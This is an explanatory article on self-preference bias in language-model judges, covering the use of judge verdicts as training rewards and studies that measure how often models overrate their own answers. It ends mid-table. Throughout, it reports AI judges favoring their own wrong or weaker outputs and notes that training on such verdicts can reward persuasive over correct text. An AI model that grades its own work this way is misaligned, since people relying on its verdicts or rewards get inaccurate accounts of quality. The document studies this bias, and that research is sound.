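# Self-preference bias when language models judge and reward their own outputs

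## How language models judge text and how their verdicts become rewards

Self-preference bias is the tendency of a language model, when it grades text, to favor its own outputs over those of other models or of people. It became a practical concern once developers began using models to grade text. Software can check a sum or a computer program, but a conversation or translation has no single correct version. Asking people to rate every slightly different version of a system is slow and expensive (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*). Developers therefore often use a judge, which is a language model prompted to score a text or to choose the better of two.

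Developers also use these verdicts as rewards in training, and sometimes a model is trained on its own verdicts. Any bias it has toward its own text can then affect what it writes later.

### Token probabilities and perplexity

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with the phrase "So long and thanks for". Their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To produce text, the software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the phrase and runs the model again. If it draws "all", the model then gives "the" a probability of 0.77, "your" 0.17, "our" 0.04 and "of" 0.02.

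The same numbers give a probability for any whole text, whoever wrote it: multiply the probability of each token given the tokens before it. The continuation "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77 = 0.339, and "all of" has 0.44 × 0.02 = 0.0088. Because every factor is at most 1, long texts end up with minute probabilities, and a good long answer would look worse than a bad short one. Perplexity corrects for this. For a text of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

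perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Text that is more predictable to the model has lower perplexity. The perplexity of "all the" is 0.339^(−1/2), or about 1.7, and that of "all of" is 0.0088^(−1/2), or about 10.7. Roughly, the model was as uncertain at each step as if it had faced 1.7 equally likely tokens for "all the" and 10.7 for "all of".

The root in the perplexity formula adjusts for length. Jurafsky and Martin calculate the probability of "I want English food" under a very simple model built from restaurant queries. The five factors, including one for the end of the sentence, give 0.25 × 0.33 × 0.0011 × 0.5 × 0.68, or about 0.000031. That is hundreds of times less probable than "all of", but the perplexity is only about 8 because the improbability is spread over more tokens.

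Perplexity depends on the model as much as on the text, so a sentence that is predictable to one model may be surprising to another. A model's own outputs tend to have low perplexity for that model because each token is drawn from its probabilities. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) confirmed this tendency by measurement in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. Low perplexity does not make a text true, however, because a common misconception can be very predictable. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, give the same warning about average surprisal per token, which is the logarithm of perplexity.

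### Scores, choices and the order of the answers

In single-answer judging, the prompt contains a question, one answer and grading instructions. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) uses a typical set of instructions. The judge awards up to five points, one each for being relevant, covering a substantial part of the question, answering its basic elements usefully, being well organized and comprehensive, and showing expert quality. It writes a justification of up to 100 words and then the total. The fourth point also requires that the answer be "clearly written from an AI Assistant's perspective", so the score depends on style as well as content. The judge is reference-free, meaning that the prompt contains no correct answer for comparison and the judge must rely on its own knowledge.

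In pairwise judging, the prompt contains two answers, labeled A and B, and the judge picks one. A bare choice hides how close the call was, so researchers often look at the probabilities behind it. The judge is itself a language model, and at the point where it is about to write its verdict it assigns some probability to the token "A" and some to "B". Wataoka and colleagues turn these into a preference score:

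score for A = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

Suppose the judge gives the token "A" a probability of 0.54 and "B" 0.36, with the remaining 0.10 on other tokens, such as the one for a tie. The score for A is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.36) = 0.6. If the judge wrote answer A, this score looks like a mild preference for its own work.

Many judges favor whichever answer appears in a certain position. This is called position bias, and it can be large. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports a test of three models on 1,120 pairs of answers, with each pair judged in both orders. The winning answer should stay the same when the order is reversed, but it changed in 25.3% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B. The direction of the bias also differs between models. *BayesJudge* (2026) counts the comparisons in which order affected the verdict on SummEval,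 a collection of text summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 had 908 such comparisons, and it chose the second answer both times in 794 of them and the first answer both times in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142, and it chose the second answer both times in 68 and the first in 38.

The standard remedy for position bias is to judge each pair twice, with the order swapped. Suppose the judge's own answer scores 0.6 when it comes first and 0.3 when it comes second. The average is 0.45, so the apparent self-preference in the first score was a preference for whichever answer came first. Wataoka and colleagues average the two scores this way. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) instead asks the judge for one of three verdicts (A, B or a tie) in each order, and counts a pair as a tie if the judge picks a different winner each time.

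Swapping the order of the answers and averaging the scores has limits. If a judge gives the second answer 0.98 whatever it contains, every answer will average 0.5, which is fair but doesn't show which answer is better. Position bias is also strongest when the two answers are close in quality, according to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). Those are presumably the pairs in which a judge's slight preference for its own text could change the result.

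Position bias can also occur when a judge scores one answer at a time on a grading scale, because the judge is still choosing from a list of possible scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) shuffled the order of the score descriptions so that each score appeared equally often in each position, and found a significant position bias across six judges and four datasets. The order of the criteria also had an effect.

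### Three routes from a verdict back to the model

The simplest way to use a model's verdicts on its own text is self-refinement, in which the model writes an answer, criticizes it, and rewrites it, sometimes several times. All of this happens in the prompt. Jurafsky and Martin point out that prompting in general doesn't change a model's weights (the numbers set by training), and that whatever the model picked up during a conversation is lost when the conversation ends. A bad verdict in self-refinement can therefore spoil an answer, but it doesn't carry over to later conversations.

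Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. In the simplest form, developers sample several answers, keep the ones the judge prefers and train the model to predict them token by token, as if people had written them. This teaches the model what to imitate but not what to avoid. Preference pairs teach both, because each contains a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one.

The usual way to learn from such pairs is direct preference optimization, or DPO. It keeps a frozen copy of the starting model and compares how far each answer's probability has moved since the start. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, set out the formula. Write π for the policy, which is the model in training seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt, and π₀ for the frozen copy. The quantity that DPO increases is

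margin = β × [log(π(preferred) / π₀(preferred)) − log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected))]

where β is a constant that sets how tightly the starting model holds the new one. A squashing function turns the margin into a number between 0 and 1, read as the probability that the preferred answer wins, and training pushes that number up. At the start both ratios are 1, the margin is 0 and the probability is 0.5. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one. With β at 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (0.69 + 0.69) = 0.14 and the probability rises only to 0.53, so there is plenty of push left. The push is strongest on pairs that the policy still ranks the wrong way round.

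DPO thus works on the difference between two answers and does not measure whether the preferred one is good. Jurafsky and Martin give an example, adapted from a real preference dataset, in which the prompt asks whether ketchup is a smoothie. The rejected answer is "Yes." The chosen answer says it doesn't know, then claims that in the US all processed, bottled foods are "smoothies". They write that many chosen answers in such datasets are poor, but that training on them still seems to help as long as the chosen answer is better than the rejected one. The benefit therefore depends on the verdict being correct.

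Reinforcement learning is the third route. The model writes an answer, something assigns it a reward, and an update makes the answer more or less probable according to that reward. In mathematics the reward can come from comparing the result with a known solution. Elsewhere a judge can supply it directly, or can label the pairs on which developers train a separate reward model. Left alone, this process can wreck a model, since the policy may drift into strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drift, and the policy is trained to maximize

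average reward − β × average of log(π(answer) / π₀(answer))

The second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. If an answer is ten times as probable as it was at the start and β is 0.1, the deduction for that answer is 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23. The penalty becomes very large for text to which the starting model gave almost no probability.

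This trade-off has an exact solution, which is the basis for DPO. The best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward / β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose β = 0.5 and there are two answers, one with a starting probability of 0.50 and a reward of 0, the other with a starting probability of 0.05 and a reward of 1. The second answer is better, but multiplying its probability by about 7.4 only raises it to 0.37 before rescaling, still below the first answer's 0.50. So even with a perfectly accurate judge, an answer that was likely under the starting model keeps an advantage. The penalty helps prevent gibberish, but it measures distance from the starting model, not whether an answer is true.

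### One prompt through a self-rewarding round

In self-rewarding training, a model's verdicts on its own outputs supply the reward. Yuan and colleagues, for example, began with Meta's Llama 2 70B and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of grading, so people helped shape the starting point. A separate, fixed model then wrote new prompts, and the model in training answered them and graded its own answers.

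Suppose the prompt is "Why do leaves change color in autumn?" The model writes four answers, which differ because the software draws tokens at random. The same model then grades each answer three times using the five-point instructions, and the software averages the three grades because they vary between attempts. The scores below are invented for illustration.

| Answer | Three gradings | Average | What happens to it |
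|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 4, 5 | 4.33 | Dropped |
| 2 | 3, 4, 3 | 3.33 | Dropped |
| 3 | 5, 4, 5 | 4.67 | Becomes the preferred answer |
| 4 | 2, 3, 3 | 2.67 | Becomes the rejected answer |

The answers with the highest and lowest scores form a preference pair. If all four answers had tied, the prompt would have produced no pair. Yuan and colleagues collected 3,964 pairs like this one and applied DPO with β at 0.1, which made higher-scoring answers like number 3 more probable relative to lower-scoring answers like number 4. The updated model then wrote and graded the answers for another round, which produced 6,942 pairs. Yuan and colleagues reported better answers after each round, with GPT-4 as the main outside judge.

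After the initial fine-tuning, no human expert checks the answers. If all four answers give the wrong reason for the color of leaves, the procedure still forms a pair, and the update favors the wrong answer that scored highest. The update also changes the judge, because the same weights produce both the answers and the verdicts. The verdicts in this round therefore partly shape the judge's standards in the next, which may be better or worse.

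Whether such a loop can be trusted depends first on whether judges favor their own work. A judge that often votes for its own answers may not be biased, since a strong model may have written the better ones. The damaging case is harmful self-preference, in which the judge favors its own answer even though it is worse. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that even then, the judge may just be guessing on a question that was too hard for it. The cause is also disputed. A judge might recognize its own text. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) summarizes a rival account, in which the judge favors whatever text has low perplexity, as its own usually does.

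The other question is what a model learns when it is repeatedly trained on such a judge's scores. If the scores follow quality, it should learn to write better answers. If they follow predictability, each round makes likely answers more likely, whether or not they are right. If persuasive writing easily raises the scores, the model learns to write persuasively.

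## How often judges overrate their own answers

Most judges overrate their own answers to some extent, but how much depends heavily on the measure. GPT-4 looks severely biased under one formula and almost fair under another, even when both use the same verdicts.

The first reports came from chatbot benchmarks. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench, in which a language model grades chatbots' answers, and Chatbot Arena, in which people vote between two chatbots. They called a judge's tendency to favor its own answers "self-enhancement bias". Early studies often compared the scores a judge gave its own answers with the scores it gave other models' answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond the Surface* that this comparison mixes bias with quality, because the judge's own answers may be better. Separating the two requires a second assessment of the same answers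 by people, other models, or a program that can check them.

### GPT-4 against human votes

Wataoka and colleagues took their second opinions from people. They used 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations, each with a user's question, answers from two models, and a human vote for one answer or for a tie. Eight of the models then judged pairs that included their own answers. The measure of bias is

bias = P(judge picks its own answer, given that people preferred it) − P(judge picks the other answer, given that people preferred that one)

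The score is the share of a judge's wins that it labels correctly minus the share of its losses that it labels correctly. A judge that is equally accurate on both scores 0. One that always votes for itself scores 1, and one that always votes against itself scores −1.

People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 pairs, and GPT-4 agreed in 1,852 of them, a rate of 0.945. People preferred the other answer in 278 pairs, and GPT-4 agreed in 118 of those, a rate of 0.425. Its bias is the difference, 0.945 − 0.425 = 0.520, the highest of the eight models. Vicuna-13b and Koala-13b, two early open chatbots, came next, and the other five models were fairly close to zero.

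Some of that 0.520 may not be favoritism. People preferred GPT-4's answer in about 88% of these pairs, so any judge that usually picks GPT-4 would also score high. A program that ignored the text and picked GPT-4's answer at random 88% of the time would correctly identify 88% of GPT-4's wins and 12% of its losses. It would score 0.76 (0.88 − 0.12), although it has no answers of its own to favor. A judge that has learned what kind of answer people usually like might similarly default to that kind in close cases, regardless of who wrote it.

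The bias also looks milder if errors in both directions offset each other. GPT-4 picked its own answer in 160 pairs where people preferred the other model's, but it picked the other model's answer in 108 pairs where people preferred GPT-4's. The difference is 52 of 2,238 pairs. GPT-4 picked itself in 89.9% of the pairs and people picked it in 87.6%, so it overrated itself by only 2.3 percentage points. It missed most of its losses, but it had so few that missing them hardly changed its overall win rate. The 2.3 points may matter most for ranking chatbots, but the missed losses are a bigger concern when training a model on its own verdicts, because those are the cases in which it had something to learn.

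Human votes also reflect taste. In one conversation, a user wrote "Please list the blue items". GPT-4 explained that it couldn't see the user's surroundings and then listed ten common blue things, while GPT-3.5-Turbo went straight to a list. People preferred the direct answer and GPT-4 preferred its own, though neither was wrong. Wataoka and colleagues looked at cases like this and found that the disagreement was often about style rather than clear factual errors.

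### Questions with known answers

Taste matters much less when one answer is right and the other is wrong. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* uses 500 mathematics problems (MATH500), 1,000 multiple-choice factual questions (MMLU) and short programming tasks that software can check (MBPP+). The 11 judges come from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and range from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each judge compares its own answers with those of the same seven opponents, from a 1-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o. Using the same opponents makes the judges comparable, because a judge that faced only weak opponents would more often have the better answer.

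To separate harmful self-preference from the legitimate kind, in which the judge picks its own answer and is right, the study looks at pairs with exactly one correct answer and calculates

legitimate share = cases where the judge picks its own correct answer / all cases where it picks its own answer

harmful rate = cases where the judge picks its own wrong answer / all cases where only the other answer is correct

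On MATH500, about 97% of Qwen2.5-72B's self-preference was legitimate, but its harmful rate was 86%. Both figures can hold because the model was seldom wrong when its opponent was right. Suppose there are 414 pairs, each with exactly one correct answer, and the judge wrote the correct one in 400 of them. If it picks its own answer in 390 of those 400 pairs and in 12 of the other 14, the legitimate share is 390 / 402, or 97%, and the harmful rate is 12 / 14, or 86%.

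Models that solved more problems were also better judges, with a correlation between solving accuracy and judging accuracy of 0.80 in mathematics, 0.71 on factual questions and 0.90 in programming. But in mathematics and on factual questions, the stronger models tended to have higher harmful rates. So as a model improves, it makes fewer mistakes but may catch a smaller share of them when it judges its own answers.

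The 86% can mislead because it is an average that gives each of the seven opponents equal weight. Qwen2.5-72B picked its own wrong answer every time against five of them, but only 53% of the time against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral-Small. Weak opponents rarely solve a problem that Qwen2.5-72B gets wrong, so some of the 100% figures are probably based on very few problems. On the factual questions, the harmful rate was 100% against the smallest Llama and 21% against GPT-4o. If Qwen2.5-72B simply always chose its own answer, the opponent should not matter this much. Presumably GPT-4o's answers were better explained and so more likely to change the verdict.

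The harmful rate also lacks a baseline for questions that are too hard for the judge. Roytburg and colleagues provide one by replacing the judge's own answer with another model's equally wrong answer.

In these tests the judges replied with a single letter. When they wrote out their reasoning first, the harmful rate on MATH500 fell from 57% to 19% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 71% to 56% for Qwen2.5-32B. Related models that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length had even lower rates, 17% and 35%, though the comparison is less direct because those models also wrote different answers. Reasoning helped less with facts, lowering Qwen2.5-14B's rate on MMLU only from 68% to 63%. This may be because a judge can find a slip in a calculation by redoing it but can't work out a fact it doesn't know.

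### Other models as the yardstick

For open-ended requests, Chen and colleagues, in *Beyond the Surface*, replace human voters with "gold judges". Three models that aren't under test (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) vote on each pair, and the majority verdict stands in for the truth. The measure is

self-preference score = win rate the judge gives itself − win rate the gold judges give it

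Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answered 500 general instructions, and each then judged the results. Qwen gave itself a win rate of 52.3%, Llama gave Qwen 50.0%, and the gold judges gave Qwen 54.5%. Compared with the gold judges, Qwen underrated itself by 2.2 points and Llama overrated itself by 4.5. Without the gold judges, Qwen would seem to favor itself, because it rated itself higher than Llama did.

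Small models overrated themselves far more. Against the same Llama model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct overrated itself by 41.7 points, compared with 2.1 for the 14-billion-parameter version. This is compatible with the finding that stronger models have higher harmful rates, because the gold-judge score averages over all pairs and opposite errors cancel, as in the calculation that reduced GPT-4's bias to 2.3 points. A strong model can therefore score near zero while missing most of its own mistakes.

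Part of the excess came from style. Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in each pair in the same "attractive" style, and left DeepSeek-V3 out of the gold judges for this test. The Llama-3.1-8B base model's score fell from 18.7 points to 7.2.

The gold judges are imperfect too. On 100 pairs that people also judged, they gave the stronger model a win rate of 66% and people gave it 63%. They agreed with people on 74% of the pairs, compared with about 54% expected by chance given those win rates. That is accurate enough to establish a bias of 41.7 points, but not to establish one of 2.1 points or to show that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct really underrates its own answers.

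### Grading against a checklist

Developers increasingly test models, and reward them in training, by having a judge mark each answer against a list of yes-or-no requirements. A requirement such as "no commas" seems to leave little room for favoritism. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested this with 12 models, each of which graded the answers of all 12. The answers were to IFEval, a set of instructions that a program can check, and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. For LiveCodeBench, each requirement was a test, and the judge had to say whether the code would pass it.

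Their measure looks only at requirements that an answer in fact fails:

ratio = rate at which the judge passes its own failures / rate at which it passes unrelated models' failures

A lenient judge passes many failures of both kinds, so dividing one rate by the other removes the effect of general leniency. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The table gives the ratios for seven of the judges, along with results from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations.

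| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.15 | 1.71 | 0.90 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |

On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but the excess was statistically clear for only two. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 had a ratio of 20, even though it was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct. The ratio can be that high because GPT-5 rarely passed other models' failures, which makes the denominator very small. For example, a judge that passes 20% of its own failures and 1% of other models' failures has a ratio of 20.

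The difficulty of spotting GPT-5's failures, which may be subtler than those of weaker models and so fool any judge, accounts for some of the effect but not most of it. Pombal and colleagues grouped the answers by how accurately all 12 judges had graded them. Within the two hardest groups, GPT-5's ratio was still about 14. It was about 7 in the next group and 0 in the easiest. Difficulty may account for more of the effect for GPT-oss-120B, an open model also made by OpenAI. Its ratio fell from 6.0 to 1.1 in the hardest group, although it stayed high in the easier ones.

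Even after grouping by difficulty, GPT-5 may misread a problem the same way when it writes the code and when it grades. It would then accept any program with the same mistake. GPT-5 also passed the failures of GPT-oss-120B about 12 times as often as those of unrelated models, which would fit either a shared misreading or a preference for a shared style.

Using a panel of judges helped only partly. When Pombal and colleagues took the majority vote of five judges from different model families, the ratio for GPT-5's answers fell from 20.2 to 4.2. It stayed above 1 partly because models from different companies tend to pass some of the same faulty code.

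HealthBench has no objectively correct verdicts, so the reference was again a majority vote, this time of five large models. After an adjustment for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 overrated its own answers by 4.6 points on a 100-point scale, and Gemma 3 4B by 10.9. Errors of that size could change how leading models rank. Judges overrated themselves more on requirements about communication or emergency referrals than on those about accuracy.

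These results complicate the finding that reasoning reduces self-preference. On IFEval, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 0.98 at its default setting and 1.63 with high reasoning effort, while its accuracy as a judge rose from 84% to 92%. GPT-5's ratio showed no clear trend. The margins of error are wide, but neither ratio showed a clear decrease. Chen and colleagues also found that a Qwen model trained to reason at length overrated itself by 4.8 points, compared with 2.6 for an ordinary model with the same base.

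The findings may be compatible, because the harmful rate measures how often a judge errs about its own answers, while the ratio compares that with how often it errs about other models' answers. Suppose that, with reasoning, a judge passes 20% of its own failed answers instead of 60%, and 10% of other models' failed answers instead of 50%. It would make far fewer mistakes but be no more impartial, since its ratio would rise from 1.2 to 2.

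### Image captions and medical answers

Judges that can read images show a similar pattern. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models each caption 4,500 images and then score all 54,000 captions. After adjusting for each judge's leniency, they calculated how many standard deviations a judge's score for its own captions was above the average score those captions received from all 12 judges.

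All 12 models had positive self-preference scores. When the judges had human captions for comparison, the scores ranged from 0.49 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.55 for GPT-4o to 3.02 for InternVL2.5-8B, close to the maximum of about 3.3 for 12 judges. The scores measure how far a judge stands apart from the others, not how many points it adds, so a small difference can produce a large score if the other judges nearly agree. One extreme judge can also distort the result. LLaVA-1.5 rated Qwen2.5-VL-7B's captions unusually low, which widened the spread of ratings. Without LLaVA-1.5, the Qwen model's score is 0.93 instead of 0.49.

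In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a caption that described some wood as beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who wasn't in the picture. Most of the judges scored the caption below average, but Gemini gave it full marks.

The most recent models still overrate themselves. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested eight, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered 620 questions that practicing US physicians had asked, and then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing who wrote them. The main measure is

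rank bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the model that wrote the answer

Rank 1 is best, so a positive number means the model ranked its own answer higher than the others did. Both terms concern the same answer, so a model doesn't look biased merely because it writes well.

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. The gap was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol, 2.22 for GPT-5.6 Terra, 0.97 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B. A simple count of wins would have given very different results because it doesn't account for the quality of the answers. Claude Opus 5 ranked itself above its competitors in 99.4% of comparisons, but the panel as a whole also put it first. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked itself above its competitors in only 18.8%, but the other judges ranked it slightly lower still.

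A small part of the 1.22-place gap arises because the rankings have no ties, so a judge that moves its own answer up must push other answers down. If every judge raised its own answer by 1.07 places, the other answers would drop by about 0.15 places each, and the gap would be 1.22.

The bias barely changed when the judges had no grading criteria. When Ansari and colleagues told the judges which model had written each answer on 200 of the questions, the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. The bias was smaller in simulated consultations with patients, between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

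However, the comparison is with seven other AI judges, and the researchers had not finished a review by physicians. A model's standards probably shape both what it writes and how it grades. A model that favors thorough answers will write them and rank them highly, and judges with other standards will disagree. That disagreement alone doesn't show which judge is right about the medicine.

### Judges that underrate their own answers

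Several studies include judges with a reverse bias, which rate their own answers lower than the yardstick does. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares how often each judge preferred its own model family's feedback on stories with how often the other judges preferred that feedback. The Gemma and Llama judges favored their own families slightly, by 3.80% and 2.63%, while the Qwen judge preferred its family's feedback less often than the other judges did.

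| Judge | Yardstick | Result |
|---|---|---|
| oasst-pythia-12b, dolly-v2-12b, stablelm-tuned-alpha-7b | Human votes (Wataoka and colleagues) | Bias slightly below 0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Three gold judges (Chen and colleagues) | 2.2 points too low |
| Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | Majority of five models on HealthBench (Pombal and colleagues) | Ratios of 0.80 and 0.71 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Majority of five models on HealthBench (Pombal and colleagues) | Ratio of 0.90 |
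| Qwen 72B | Other judges of story feedback | 2.78% too low for its family |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 | Seven other judges' scores (Ansari and colleagues) | 0.75 and 0.09 too low on a 5-point scale |

Some of these cases of reverse bias depend on which models are compared. Claude Haiku 4.5's ratio rises from 0.90 to 1.13 when the comparison includes only models whose answers are about as good as its own. Under the same restriction, the Llama ratios stay below 1, at 0.82 for Scout and 0.71 for Maverick. But Maverick had a ratio of 1.34 on LiveCodeBench, so a model that underrates its own answers on one task can overrate them on another.

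GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own medical answers lower scores than the other judges did, but still ranked them above competing answers in 93.7% of comparisons. Terra probably grades all answers strictly, which would lower its scores relative to the other judges' without affecting its rankings.

Even if a model overrates its own answers, this could be harmless in training if it overrates them all by the same amount. The self-rewarding method of Yuan and colleagues compares a model's answers only with one another, so adding half a point to all four answers to a prompt would not change which ones are preferred and rejected. Overrating does harm when it raises some answers' scores more than others, especially when those answers are wrong.

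## Separating favoritism from a judge's ordinary mistakes

A judge that gets a question wrong is often bad at grading other answers to it too. This complicates any measure of harmful self-preference, because a judge's own answer tends to lose on questions the judge finds hard. If the judge can't tell which of two answers is right and picks at random, it will choose its own wrong answer half the time, so its measured rate of harmful self-preference will be 50% even though it doesn't favor its own answers.

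A judge can also be confidently wrong. A model that has learned that the capital of Australia is Sydney will write "Sydney" and later prefer "Sydney" to "Canberra", no matter who wrote each answer. Roytburg and colleagues designed their control to separate favoritism from both kinds of mistake.

### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

A judge's overall bias is how often it votes for itself minus how often its answer really is better. Roytburg and colleagues split this into two parts:

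bias = unearned credit − unrecognized merit

unearned credit = share of pairs the judge lost × its average vote for itself in those pairs

unrecognized merit = share of pairs the judge won × its average vote against itself in those pairs

A vote here is a probability between 0 and 1, averaged over both orders of the answers, but the formula also works for plain verdicts. For example, GPT-4 overrated itself by 2.3 points relative to human votes, which is 7.1 points of unearned credit (160 of 2,238 pairs) minus 4.8 points of unrecognized merit (108 pairs).

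Harmful self-preference can occur only when a judge gives its own answer credit it didn't earn, so the control covers only those cases. The researchers start with a question on which the judge's answer lost to a reference model's answer, according to an answer key or a panel of gold judges. They then look for other models whose answers to that question also lost to the reference. They substitute each of these answers for the judge's own and have the judge vote again.

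excess = vote for its own losing answer − average vote for the matched stand-ins

Suppose the reference model solved a mathematics problem and the judge did not. The judge gives its own wrong answer 0.70 when it comes first and 0.50 when it comes second, an average of 0.60. Against the same correct answer, it gives the wrong answers of two other models 0.56 and 0.48, an average of 0.52. The excess is the difference between these averages, 0.08. The judge gave almost as much to wrong answers it hadn't written, so the 0.60 alone would overstate its harmful self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues average the excess over all the questions a judge lost and use a paired t-test to check whether it is reliably above zero.

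### What the control removes

When the control was applied to the experiments of four earlier studies, with 37,448 pairs in all, about 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded it. The other 89.6% also appeared when the judge was voting on a wrong answer that was not its own.

According to the body of the paper, the judges' trouble with the questions explains 89.6% of the self-preference effect. The abstract is confusing because it says that 51% of the earlier findings remain statistically significant, "covering 89.6% of total self-preference probability mass", which sounds as if most of the effect had survived. The detailed results are consistent with the body of the paper. They cover 54 combinations of judge and task, of which 28 (52%) have a significant excess. The 89.6% is the plain average of the percentage reductions in 50 of these combinations, leaving out four that involve news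 summaries. With those four included, the average reduction is 93.5%.

The average percentage reduction is a rough guide, because a judge with a negative excess counts as a reduction of more than 100% and offsets the judges that do favor themselves. In the raw numbers, the average vote for a judge's own losing answer was 38.8% across the same 50 combinations, and the average excess was 4.8 points, or about 12% of that vote. The excess was zero or negative in 21 of the 54 combinations, but in a few it was a third or more of the original figure.

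| Judge | Task | Vote for its own losing answer | Excess over stand-ins | Lost items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | MATH500 | 54.1% | 20.0 points | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MMLU | 62.0% | 19.3 | 50 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU | 65.4% | 23.3 | 58 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MATH500 | 21.4% | −3.8 | 50 |
| Gemma-2-9B | AlpacaEval (general requests) | 43.5% | 22.9 | 324 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | AlpacaEval | 22.3% | 11.9 | 873 |
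| Qwen2.5-0.5B | AlpacaEval | 49.8% | −0.2 | 1,476 |
| GPT-4 | XSum (news summaries) | 47.2% | −22.8 | 104 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | CNN/DailyMail (news summaries) | 46.8% | −22.2 | 114 |

The control changes which judges look biased. On AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5-0.5B had the highest raw figure of eight judges but no excess. Its vote of 49.8% is what a judge would produce by guessing or by always choosing the same position. That probably explains why Chen and colleagues found that it overrated itself by 41.7 points. A judge that splits its votes evenly awards itself about half the wins, and the gold judges gave this model far fewer. Qwen2.5-32B had the lowest raw figure of the eight and the second-highest excess.

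Larger models still tend to favor themselves more. On MMLU, the excess rises through the Qwen2.5 family, from 2.8 points for the 3-billion-parameter model to 10.3, 12.9, 17.1 and 19.3 for the largest. But larger models also make fewer mistakes, which leaves fewer items to measure. The 20-point excess of Qwen2.5-72B on MATH500 comes from only 20 items. The excess was positive against all six opponents with a result, but it ranged from 4.9 points against Mistral-7B to 38.8 against GPT-3.5-Turbo. Small samples can also hide an effect. Qwen2.5-7B had an excess of 9.4 points on MATH500, which just missed significance with 29 items.

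The Mistral-7B result also suggests that many of these mistakes aren't guesses. When Mistral-7B was right and Qwen2.5-72B was wrong, Qwen gave its own answer 99.6% and other models' wrong answers about 95%. It was nearly certain and nearly always wrong, whichever model wrote the answer. Showing that such a judge has no favoritism doesn't make it safe as a source of rewards. In self-rewarding training, all the competing answers come from one model, so the judge can't favor its own answers over another model's. Random votes would partly cancel out over thousands of pairs, but a consistent preference for wrong answers would not.

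Roytburg and colleagues also compared how decisive the votes were by measuring their entropy, which is highest when the judge is split evenly between two answers. A judge that was unsure about its own losing answers tended to be unsure about the stand-ins too (correlation 0.85). This supports their view that question difficulty drives much of the voting.

### How well the stand-ins match

Two answers that both lost aren't necessarily equally bad. One wrong solution may contain a single slip in the last line while another is nonsense. If a strong judge's mistakes are better written than those of its stand-ins, some of the excess is a reaction to the writing. Length may matter too, because matching answers by outcome doesn't equalize their length. In Ansari and colleagues' medical rankings, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average.

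A poor match can also push the excess below zero, which may have happened with the news summaries from the original study of self-preference in summarization. The stand-ins for GPT-4 were Llama-3.1-405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes-3-405B. These newer models may have written better summaries than GPT-4 did, even when both lost to the reference. The negative figures are therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 is biased against itself.

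Overall, the judges and their stand-ins had similar success rates, with a correlation of 0.85. Roytburg and colleagues also tried two stricter kinds of matching on the mathematics, factual and programming tasks. One kept only the two models closest to the judge in accuracy, and the other kept only stand-ins that had given the same wrong answer as the judge.

| Judge | Excess, all stand-ins | Closest two in accuracy | Same wrong answer |
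|---|---|---|---|
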